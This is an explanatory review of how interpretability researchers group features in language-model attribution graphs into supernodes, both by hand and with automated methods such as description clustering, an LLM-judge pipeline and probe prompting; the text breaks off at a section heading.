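# Automated grouping of attribution-graph features into supernodes

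## What supernodes are and how analysts build them by hand

A supernode is a set of nodes in an attribution graph that someone has merged under a single label. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a language model from one prompt to one output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, draw these graphs to answer questions such as whether a model found the intermediate answer when solving a two-step question. Even after heavy trimming, a graph commonly has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates, which is too many to read. Analysts therefore group related nodes, name the groups, and reason about the much smaller diagram that results.

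People did this grouping by hand for the first attribution graphs. Since late 2025, several research teams have published methods that automate it. Judging those methods depends on knowing what the hand-made groups were for and how people chose them.

A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. "Texas" isn't in the prompt or the answer, and researchers call this kind of unstated middle step the intermediate hop. A model might take the same two steps, or it might go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two appeared together so often in its training text.

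### Features and transcoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) uses many artificial neurons to process each position separately. Both parts read from and add to the residual stream, a running vector at each position.

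A typical neuron fires for several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to interpret. One such network, a transcoder, takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. These units are called features. Many of them fire for something a person can name, such as the word "digital" and related words, or the position just before a state capital. The better-known sparse autoencoder has the same kind of units but reconstructs a model's activity at a single point. Transcoders are more useful for tracing a computation because they reconstruct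 the step from an MLP's input to its output.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method that most later work follows. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they use a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer ℓ reads the residual stream x at that layer, and the activations of all the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

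where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1 … ℓ

A per-layer transcoder is simpler and takes less compute than a cross-layer one, but it writes only to its own layer. This matters for grouping because a cross-layer transcoder does some of the merging in advance. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

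### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model, which runs on readable features instead of neurons. This model only roughly copies the original, and its errors compound from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the two models' most likely next tokens matched on half of a varied set of prompts.

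To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy. They run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns (how strongly each position drew on each earlier one) and the scaling factors in its normalization steps, and hold both fixed in the copy. They also add an error term to supply whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The corrected copy, which they call the local replacement model, has exactly the original's output on this prompt. It may compute that output differently, so they treat what they find in it as hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model.

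Freezing attention also makes the arithmetic simple. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, so one feature's effect on a later one is a multiplication. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge between them has weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up every path, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, from what s writes to what t reads. Paths that run through another feature do not count here; they show up as chains of edges. Adding all the edges into a feature gives its activation before thresholding, with nothing left over.

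The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. *Circuit Tracing* includes only enough output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten. A feature gets a separate node at every token position where it fires. Error nodes have only outgoing edges and can't be interpreted. Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows the information that attention moved but not why attention focused on those positions. It therefore leaves out the most interesting part of the computation on prompts where that choice matters most, such as picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

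### Pruning by influence

About a hundred features fire at each token position, and the edges can run into the millions even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph down by ranking nodes on their influence, meaning a node's total effect on the output through paths of any length. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on, and the whole series has a closed form:

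B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence is its entry in B for the output tokens, weighted by how probable each of those tokens is.

Suppose, in the Dallas graph, that the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature (one that pushes the model to output that word) and 40% from a Texas feature. Suppose also that "say Austin" gets half of its own input from Texas and half from a "say a capital" feature. Texas then has influence 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, "say Austin" has 0.6, and "say a capital" has 0.3. Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down until the next node would push the running total past a chosen share of the sum. Texas alone accounts for 44% of the sum and Texas plus "say Austin" for 81%, so a threshold of 0.85 keeps those two and drops "say a capital". A strict threshold can therefore remove half of a mechanism before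 an analyst sees the graph.

*Circuit Tracing* uses a default pruning threshold of 0.8 for nodes, then 0.98 for the edges among the remaining nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. On one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 left 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes, respectively. Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence ranking on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn. A feature's influence predicted the effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

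The thresholds do not carry over between set-ups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, trace Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders, and a threshold of 0.7 leaves them with roughly 585 nodes. They need a threshold of 0.4 to get 40 to 80. Their prompts differ from Ameisen and colleagues', which explains some of the difference, but per-layer transcoders also spread the same concept over more nodes. Even at 0.4, the Dallas prompt leaves 42 features, which is still a lot to keep track of.

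### The Dallas circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the word "Fact:" in front of it. They read the features, sorted them into supernodes and drew the connections between the groups. The "Dallas" group excites a "Texas" group, and the "capital" group excites a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", and both also push the output towards "Austin" directly. The model therefore does go through Texas, but it also uses a shortcut, because "Dallas" features have direct positive connections to "Austin" features.

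After settling on the groups and their labels, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model by setting one group's features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", had little effect on "say a capital", and made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced completions that were not capitals. They also ran the same question about Oakland and collected its California features. When they activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas", the model answered "Sacramento".

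Ameisen and colleagues worked with groups of features because they think a single feature usually contributes only part of a component of the mechanism, and that a group better approximates the whole component.

### How an analyst builds the groups

The analyst works in an interactive viewer that places each node at the token position where it fires. Patel and colleagues note that people who trace circuits often begin at the output and search backward. In the Dallas graph, this means clicking the output "Austin", choosing a node from the list of those with the strongest edges into it, and then looking at that node's strongest inputs.

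Analysts interpret each node along the way using two kinds of evidence in the viewer. The first is a set of text snippets, with the strongest activations at the top and a sample of weaker ones below. The second is a list of the tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses. Features near the input and near the output are the easiest to interpret. For example, *Circuit Tracing* labels one feature "digital" because it fires strongly on "digital" and "digitize" and on little else. Another feature fires on a variety of tokens, but "dag" comes next in every snippet and tops the list of tokens it promotes, so it is a "say dag" feature.

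Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the analyst may have to look at their neighbours in the graph as well. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, the team could plot a feature's response to every possible sum, and found that they had misread a number of features from the snippets alone.

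Once a node looks relevant, the analyst pins it with a modified click, and it appears in a separate panel with the other pinned nodes. Holding down the "g" key and clicking on several pinned nodes merges them. The analyst types a name for the group, and the viewer's panel gradually turns into the kind of diagram that Lindsey and colleagues published. The edges between groups need a rule of their own. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues compute

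edge(S→T) = Σ_t [ f(t) · Σ_s A(t,s) ] / Σ_t f(t)

where t runs over the members of T, s runs over the members of S, A(t,s) is the normalized edge from s to t, and f(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. The result is a weighted average of how much of each member's input comes from S, and members that mostly echo their own group count for less.

Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, have similar ties to the input tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. Which of these criteria matters depends on the claim the analyst wants to make. They also generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. In their acronym example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and has to produce "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each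 for the word in different cases and contexts. They group the three into one supernode because all three excite the same later nodes and the only thing that matters about the word on this prompt is that it starts with D.

A feature can therefore belong to a group because of one facet of its meaning. In the Dallas graph, one feature responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal facet isn't particularly relevant to the question, so the feature serves simply as a Texas feature, though Lindsey and colleagues point out that the legal facet may matter on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues go further with a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name, because it shares the relevant facet on that prompt.

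This practice is sensible but loose. Two careful analysts with different claims in mind could group the same graph's features differently without either making a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues call the supernode a "not-very-principled" abstraction. They do not try to measure how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to judge.

They also tried to automate the step by clustering features by their decoder vectors, which record what a feature writes into the model, and by the graph's adjacency matrix, which records what connects to what. They concluded that "no automated method was sufficient" for the range of groupings they needed. They give no figures, so it is unclear how badly the clustering did, but the reasons for merging features suggest why it would struggle. A feature's decoder vector is the same on every prompt, while the facet of the feature that matters changes with the prompt.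 The adjacency matrix does change with the prompt, but it does not record what any feature means.

### Why one concept takes up so many nodes

Part of the duplication comes from how transcoders learn. A transcoder with more features tends to split a broad concept into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* gives the example of "math", which may split into "algebra" and "geometry". Ameisen and colleagues ran into this when they looked for a "say during" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all twelve. In their smallest transcoder, with 300,000 features, the most general feature fired on six. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features fired on only one prompt. A larger transcoder captures more of the model's computation but leaves the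 analyst with more features to merge.

A problem related to splitting is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. The general feature then represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An analyst who picked only the general feature would miss the concept in the excluded cases.

Graphs also gain nodes because a feature has a separate node at every token where it fires, so a feature that stays active across a phrase has several. Lindsey and colleagues found that these repeated nodes typically have similar incoming and outgoing edges, so merging them usually loses little information.

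In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so layer after layer amplifies the same concept to keep it from fading into the background. With per-layer transcoders, each round of amplification produces its own features for that concept. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed all of them into features in layer 1, and on a similar prompt the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

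In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in a chain. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the underlying model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is tidier but less faithful, and a person who merged the seven Copenhagen nodes by hand would risk losing the same information.

### What it costs, and who still does it

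Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the time to test it by intervention. Patel and colleagues cite the same range for annotating a graph in full. The estimate comes from people who had built the tools and spent months using them, and it describes cases where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At this rate, one person would need six months to a year of full-time work to analyse a thousand graphs, so nobody surveys a model's behaviour this way. Analysts instead pick a handful of prompts that they already expect to be interesting.

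Producing the graphs is now much easier than reading them. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the open-source library *circuit-tracer* as Anthropic Fellows. It computes a graph for any model with suitable transcoders, opens it in the viewer described above, and lets the user set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. In *Open source circuit tracing*, which announced the library, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for circuits in graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, offers the same tracing without requiring any code. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes the intended use, in which a user generates a graph, builds a subgraph from their own hypotheses, and then steers single nodes or whole supernodes. The library also includes 15 hand-annotated graphs, which now serve as reference answers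 for automatic methods.

Newer tools still have users group features by hand. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that similar features recur across layers and fill graphs with duplicates. Their main remedy is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. The software writes feature descriptions automatically, but users define the clusters themselves, connect them with edges and run interventions on them.

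Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether Qwen-3 models plan a word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that already represents "accountant" should choose "an" over "a". They computed a graph for every example in their datasets, then visualized a subset and grouped and labelled similar features by eye. For measurements across whole datasets, they instead counted a feature as a planning feature if it fired on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in five of its ten top texts. This rule picked out much the same features as their manual search, but it requires knowing the planned word in advance.

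## Grouping by feature descriptions, with a language model as judge

A feature description summarizes in a line or two much of what an analyst learns from the feature's snippets and promoted tokens. The simplest way to automate grouping is to merge features with similar descriptions. Software can compare the descriptions numerically, or a language model can read and sort them.

### Clustering embedded descriptions

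The numerical version relies on a text embedding model, a network that turns a passage into a long vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. If two descriptions have vectors u and v, the usual measure of their similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A clustering algorithm then collects descriptions that lie near one another.

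*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) groups sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B by their descriptions. It uses the short explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia, covering 16,384 features in each of the model's 26 layers, and turns each explanation into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For each layer, it forms 10, 30 or 90 clusters with Ward's method, which starts with every feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. It labels each cluster with the five words most typical of its descriptions compared with those of the other clusters.

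The map is meant for browsing. A user who wants a feature about plants or superheroes can zoom into a region with a label such as "environmental" or "individuals" and look around. Even at the finest setting, a cluster holds about 180 features on average. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 toolkit for analysing text, uses the same method for search, picking out the hundred or so features whose labels lie closest to a key phrase. In both cases the user only needs features on the right topic.

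Clustering features by the similarity of their descriptions can merge features that play different roles in an attribution graph. For example, one feature may represent Texas while another pushes the model to output "Texas" next. Both descriptions would mention Texas, its cities and the token "Texas", so their vectors would lie close together and a clustering algorithm would probably merge them. But on the Dallas prompt, the first feature is the intermediate hop that leads to "Austin", while the second pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A feature that suppresses "Texas" could easily end up in the same cluster too. The features "capital" and "say a capital" present the same problem.

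Embedding also ignores the prompt, a weakness it shares with clustering by decoder vectors. Ward's method puts every feature into some cluster, even though many nodes in a graph have little to do with the question.

### How far to trust a description

Any method that compares descriptions also inherits their mistakes. For example, GPT-4o-mini described one feature as "references to plants and plant-related topics", but Li and colleagues found that a text about a factory also activated it strongly. The feature seems to respond mainly to the word "plant", which the description misses. They found this by ranking texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar their embeddings are to the description's, then looking for texts where the two ranks disagree.

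Balcells and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked related features from different layers into a graph and found that communities of linked features often had similar descriptions. When two linked features had apparently unrelated descriptions, the cause was sometimes a wrong label from GPT-3.5.

Part of the trouble comes from how the descriptions are generated. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline in which a language model reads texts on which a feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. The pipeline costs about $200 per million features. If the model sees only the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, it writes a precise description that misses the weaker activations. Sampling texts from the whole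 range of activation can produce a description too broad to mean much.

Some features are also hard to describe from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words about reputation. It fires in many different contexts where such a word is likely to come next, so describing those contexts means approximating the model's own prediction, but the feature's effect on the output is simple to state. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested this more widely. Descriptions written from top-activating texts were typically better at predicting what activates a feature, but generally worse at capturing its effect on the output. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the most faithful descriptions.

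*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes an attribution-graph feature that peaks on "is" in the original prompt. It looks like a detector for that word, but its behaviour on other prompts shows that it promotes "capital".

### Having a language model sort the descriptions

A language model can read the prompt along with the feature descriptions, and it can leave features out. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) tests a basic version of this approach as a baseline. On 50-node circuits from Gemma-2-2B, the baseline scored 58.2% and the paper's own method scored 60.5% on how well a second model could recognize a group's members. Circuits of 200 nodes didn't fit into the language model's context window.

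Patel and colleagues get around this limit by working in batches. They use GPT-5 mini for every step, starting with the descriptions. For each feature, they give the model five activating texts from Neuronpedia with the trigger tokens marked, the tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses, and the prompt under study. The instructions tell the model to treat the activating texts as the main evidence, to consider promoted tokens only when they form a clear pattern, and to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguities.

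The output is a label of one to five words and a brief elaboration. On the Dallas prompt, GPT-5 mini labelled one feature "say capital city" because it fires on words like "in" and "from" before a location and promotes names such as Washington and Beijing. It labelled another "capital (economics)" because its texts are about loans and raising capital. To check the descriptions, Patel and colleagues gave a language model the evidence for one feature and ten candidate descriptions, nine of which belonged to other features. The model picked the right one 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is good, but a reader could still confuse a fair number of the descriptions with those of other features.

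The grouping has three phases, and in each one GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the traced model's three most likely next tokens.

1. **Discover.** GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the highest node influence, proposes named supernodes and sorts the features into them. The instructions ask it to prefer two narrow groups over one vague one, because a later phase can merge groups but can't easily recover a lost distinction.
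2. **Assign.** It receives the remaining features in batches of 50, along with the current groups and the reason for each. It can add a feature to an existing group, leave it ungrouped or, rarely, start a new group.
3. **Refine.** It reviews all the groups with their members, and may rename groups, merge equivalent ones, move misplaced features and dissolve irrelevant groups. If nothing clearly needs fixing, it should change nothing.

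The first phase matters most, since it creates nearly all the groups. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on the 15 hand-annotated graphs that come with *circuit-tracer*, varying how many features they gave it. Given the top 50 features, it grouped 27 of them into about seven supernodes, with an average of 4 members each. Given the whole graph, it grouped 208 features into only about eight supernodes, with an average of 26 members each. Without the last phase, there were 11 groups, so refining removed about a quarter of them.

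The cost of annotating a graph grows roughly in proportion to its number of features. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and one of about 585 features costs about $0.60. Annotating a thousand small graphs would cost about $50, while an analyst would need months to do the same work.

### The written rules

Much of the method consists of the model's instructions, which run to several pages and turn analysts' informal habits into explicit rules. Patel and colleagues give the most weight to the rule that features that represent X, features that promote X and features that suppress X must go into separate groups, a distinction that embeddings blur. A single misplaced member is enough reason to split a group.

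GPT-5 mini decides between the first two cases by looking at where the feature fires. If the marked tokens are content words, such as "Texas" and "Houston", the feature represents the concept. If they are structural words, such as "in" or "of", and the same concept comes right after them in text after text, it is a "say X" feature. Patel and colleagues treat "say X" as the stronger claim and tell the model to name the plain concept when in doubt. This default is sensible, but it will tend to put "say Texas" features among the Texas features more often than the reverse.

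How fine the groups should be depends on the prompt. In general, a distinction is worth keeping if it helps explain why the model gave this output and not another. On the Dallas question, features for neighbouring Southern states may share a supernode while Texas features get their own. Supernode names should be specific, so "say California" is better than "say a place" if the descriptions consistently mention California.

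Similarly, because a prompt uses each word in one sense, the instructions tell the model to put features for any other sense into a single fallback group. On the Dallas prompt, this would put "capital (economics)" into a group such as "capital (general)", separate from the features for capital cities.

Weak or isolated features stay ungrouped, as do nearly all features for grammar and punctuation. The grammar rule causes problems on prompts about grammar. Patel and colleagues remind the judge that "Ungrouped" is "not a failure". They make an exception for competing answers. If the question is about one language, a group for another language stays in the graph because it may represent another candidate answer.

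### Finding the intermediate hop

The Dallas question has a known middle step, so it makes a natural test. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts of the same form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. For example, a model completing "The capital of the country containing Mumbai is" should go through India to reach New Delhi. They ran the pipeline on each prompt's graph and checked whether any supernode was named after the middle step.

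The pipeline produced a supernode for the hop in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, a person reading the graph found features for the hop that the pipeline had failed to group. The third graph contained no features for the hop after pruning.

GPT-5 mini reads the prompt before it names any groups, so it could create an "India" group by answering the question itself. Patel and colleagues guard against this by requiring group names to come from the members' descriptions and not from the prompt. The pipeline didn't invent a hop in the one graph without hop features, which is reassuring but is a single case. The steering results are better evidence that the groups contain features that affect the answer, since suppressing the recovered groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely.

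The test is also easy. The hop is always a well-known place name, which is the kind of label the instructions favour. The search for the hop accepts "say X" labels too, so a graph with a "say India" group but no "India" group would pass, even though the rules are strictest about keeping those two apart. I read the 97 as evidence that the pipeline rarely misses a prominent, nameable concept, but as much weaker evidence that the rest of each diagram is right.

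### Screening a thousand graphs

Automated annotation makes it practical to look for interesting graphs without deciding in advance what to look for. To try this, Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, keeping only those where Gemma-2-2B's top prediction was the true next word, the model gave that word a probability of at most 0.8, and the word carried some meaning of its own. The pipeline annotated all 1,000 graphs, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, scored each one from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether the graph has a hidden intermediate concept, whether several candidate answers compete, and whether the mechanism differs from what a knowledgeable person would expect.

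Patel and colleagues used the scores to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two interesting. In the first, the model completed the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had several supernodes about rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. That is plausible, but "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the river features could reflect this association without any plan for the rest of the sentence. Steering the river features and checking how the later words change would help distinguish these explanations.

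The second prompt was about the Academy Award won by the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*, and the model predicted "Animated". The graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and movies, which match the award categories among the most likely next words. The model seems to prepare several continuations in parallel. The exception for rival answers keeps this kind of structure in the graph.

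Finding two interesting graphs out of ten is reasonable for a few hours of reading, but it is hard to say how much the judge contributed. Patel and colleagues did not read ten random graphs for comparison, and nobody knows how many of the other 990 are interesting. Most of the examples in the judge's instructions come from earlier circuit-tracing work, such as the hidden "Texas" step, so the screening probably favours mechanisms that researchers already know about. The judge also has to say whether the supernodes form a chain of reasoning steps, but its input doesn't include the edges between them, so it has to infer the chain from their names.

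### Raw neurons and transcoder features

The pipeline groups features by their descriptions, so it should work on a model's own MLP neurons as well as on transcoder features. Using neurons would avoid having to train a transcoder. Patel and colleagues tested this on the same 100 capital-city prompts, building the neuron graphs with the code from *ADAG* by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can respond to different things, so they wrote a separate description for each sign.

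| | MLP neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Nodes in a supernode | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share grouped | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Patel and colleagues take the gap as a sign that many neurons have no clean concept, but some of it comes from the set-up. They kept about 150 neurons per graph so that the number of grouped nodes would be similar. This adds many nodes with little influence, which the pipeline tends to leave out. The same happens with transcoder features. On the 15 hand-annotated graphs, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 features but only 45% of the top 150. Those graphs use different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that with the same number of nodes per graph, the gap would be closer to two to one than three to one.

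The neuron graphs also lacked some supernodes that the transcoder graphs had. For Burlington, the neuron graph had no Vermont supernode. For Wilmington, Delaware, it had none for Philadelphia or New Jersey.

This gap is more puzzling because Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) later showed, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

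Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of features but fired far more often than the rest. In late layers, they typically made up about half of all activations. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40% of the attribution-graph nodes in the last third of the layers. In early layers, their share was a third or less.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report two findings that may explain why the pipeline groups so many more of the transcoder's nodes, even though many nodes are neurons in either case. First, a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are more mixed. Second, in the layer of Gemma 3 4B where they measured this, a neuron feature fired only about a third as often as the neuron it copies, so the transcoder seems to drop many of the neuron's weaker activations.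 A neuron may therefore appear in a graph for a reason that its five top texts don't show, and GPT-5 mini would then group it wrongly or leave it out.

The other possible reason is that transcoders have features for narrow concepts that neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at 1,500 two-word phrases and picked the best-matching unit for each. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Vermont may be a similar case. Under both explanations, the gap should be larger in early layers, and counting the grouped nodes in each layer would be a simple way to check.

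Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and found that the neuron features reappeared, while the other features varied much more. In a graph from a retrained transcoder, a supernode made mostly of those other features might have different members or be hard to find at all. Nobody seems to have tested whether supernodes are more stable than the features in them.

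### What the pipeline ignores

GPT-5 mini receives only an ID and a description for each feature, without the feature's layer, the token position where it fires, or its edges. Patel and colleagues chose this to find out how well the simplest approach would work, and they list all three omissions as limitations.

Leaving out position puts two Texas features in one group even if one fires on "Dallas" and the other on the last word of the prompt. This is sometimes harmless, but if the first feature drives the second, the merged diagram no longer shows the model carrying the state's name forward to the position where it is used. Leaving out layers similarly hides chains of features that build on one another.

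Two of the grouping rules concern cause and effect, but GPT-5 mini doesn't see the graph's edges, which are direct evidence of it. One rule requires groups to "feel connected" to at least one other group, and another requires GPT-5 mini to keep the distinctions that explain why the model chose its output. GPT-5 mini has to apply both rules using the feature descriptions and its own assumptions about how someone would solve the problem. If the traced model solves it in an unusual way, the diagram may show a more conventional method than the one the model used.

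Arora and colleagues raise the related objection that top-activating texts and promoted tokens describe a feature at the token where it fires, and can miss causes much earlier in the text or effects much later. They also often found features with similar inputs that push the output in opposite directions, and a description based mainly on activating texts can easily make such features look alike. Patel and colleagues found descriptions inadequate on addition problems, where the supernode labels were too coarse to show the mechanisms that earlier work had found.

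## Grouping by responses to probe prompts

A feature description summarizes how a feature behaves on texts from a large general collection, few of which relate to the prompt under study. Probe prompting instead tests the features on a few short, new sentences that a language model writes about the concepts in the prompt. Software measures how each feature in the graph responds to these sentences, and a fixed set of rules sorts the features into named groups. The language model only helps to write the test, whereas in the pipeline of Patel and colleagues a language model decides which features belong together.

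Birardi (2025) tried the method on five prompts, including the Dallas question, in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. A June 2026 revision co-written with Gonçalo Paulo, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, extends it to four families of factual questions, about US state capitals, books, products and paintings. Both versions use a public cross-layer transcoder to trace Gemma-2-2B.

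### Writing the probes

The pipeline starts from an attribution graph and keeps the features that most influence the answer. On the Dallas prompt, the first version kept 39 features. A language model then lists the prompt's main concepts, such as the city of Dallas, the state of Texas and the relation "capital". The user can edit the list before the pipeline continues.

Each concept gets a probe, a short sentence that leads up to the concept's name. The probe for Dallas is "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", preceded by the word "entity" to mark the type of concept. Another probe defines a state's seat of government and ends with "is the capital city". A prompt usually gets four or five probes, all built around "is". The Dallas question also ends in "is", so the probes show what a feature does at the point where the model must answer.

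The software then runs Gemma-2-2B on every probe and records each feature's activation at each token. For 40 features and five probes, this takes 10 to 15 minutes on one GPU. Birardi estimates that the whole pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt, compared with about two hours for an experienced analyst.

### From activations to roles

The software condenses these activations into a signature for each feature. On a single probe, the most important entry is the peak token, the one where the feature fires most strongly. Another is the sparsity ratio, which measures how concentrated the activity is:

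sparsity = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

A feature that fires on one token out of ten and nowhere else scores 0.9. A feature that fires equally on every token scores 0. Four numbers then summarize the feature's behaviour across the probes:

- **Peak consistency** is the share of probes on which the feature peaks on the same token.
- **Distinct peaks** is the number of different tokens on which it peaks.
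- **Share of functional peaks** is how often it peaks on a function word, such as "is", "the" or "of", and not on a content word, such as "Texas". The software has a fixed list of about 87 English function words.
- **Median sparsity** is the middle value of its sparsity ratios.

There are also two confidence scores, for how reliably the feature peaks on function words and on content words. The rules use these numbers and the feature's layer to assign it one of four roles. The software tries the rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

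| Order | Role | Conditions | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-token detector | Peak consistency of at least 0.80 and only one distinct peak | Texas |
| 2 | "Say X" | At least 50% functional peaks, functional confidence of at least 0.90, layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| 3 | Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | (containing) related |
| 4 | Concept detector | Layer 3 or earlier, or content-word confidence of at least 0.50 | city |

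The order of the rules matters because they overlap. A layer-1 feature that fires weakly across a whole phrase meets the conditions for both a relationship feature and a concept detector, and it is labeled a relationship feature because that rule comes first. The 2025 text instead describes scoring each candidate role, with weights of 0.4 for peak consistency, 0.3 for confidence, 0.2 for whether the layer is typical for the role and 0.1 for sparsity, and choosing the role with the highest score.

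The software then names a detector after the content word on which it peaks most strongly, and a relationship feature after the content word with the highest total activation over all the probes. A "say X" feature peaks on a function word, so the software searches up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word and uses that as X. The function word determines the direction of the search, which runs forward from "is" and both ways from a comma, and should run backward from a possessive "'s".

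Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. "Texas", "(Texas) related" and "Say (Texas)" therefore stay separate, whereas clustering by embedded descriptions tends to blur them together. The final step doesn't consider meaning, so the software doesn't merge names that mean nearly the same thing. The Dallas and Oakland graphs, for example, contain both a "capital" and a "seat" supernode, and another two about "United". The words "seat" and "United" don't occur in the original prompts. They come from probes about the seat of government and the United States, which is shortened to "United" because the software names features after single tokens.

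### The "say capital" feature

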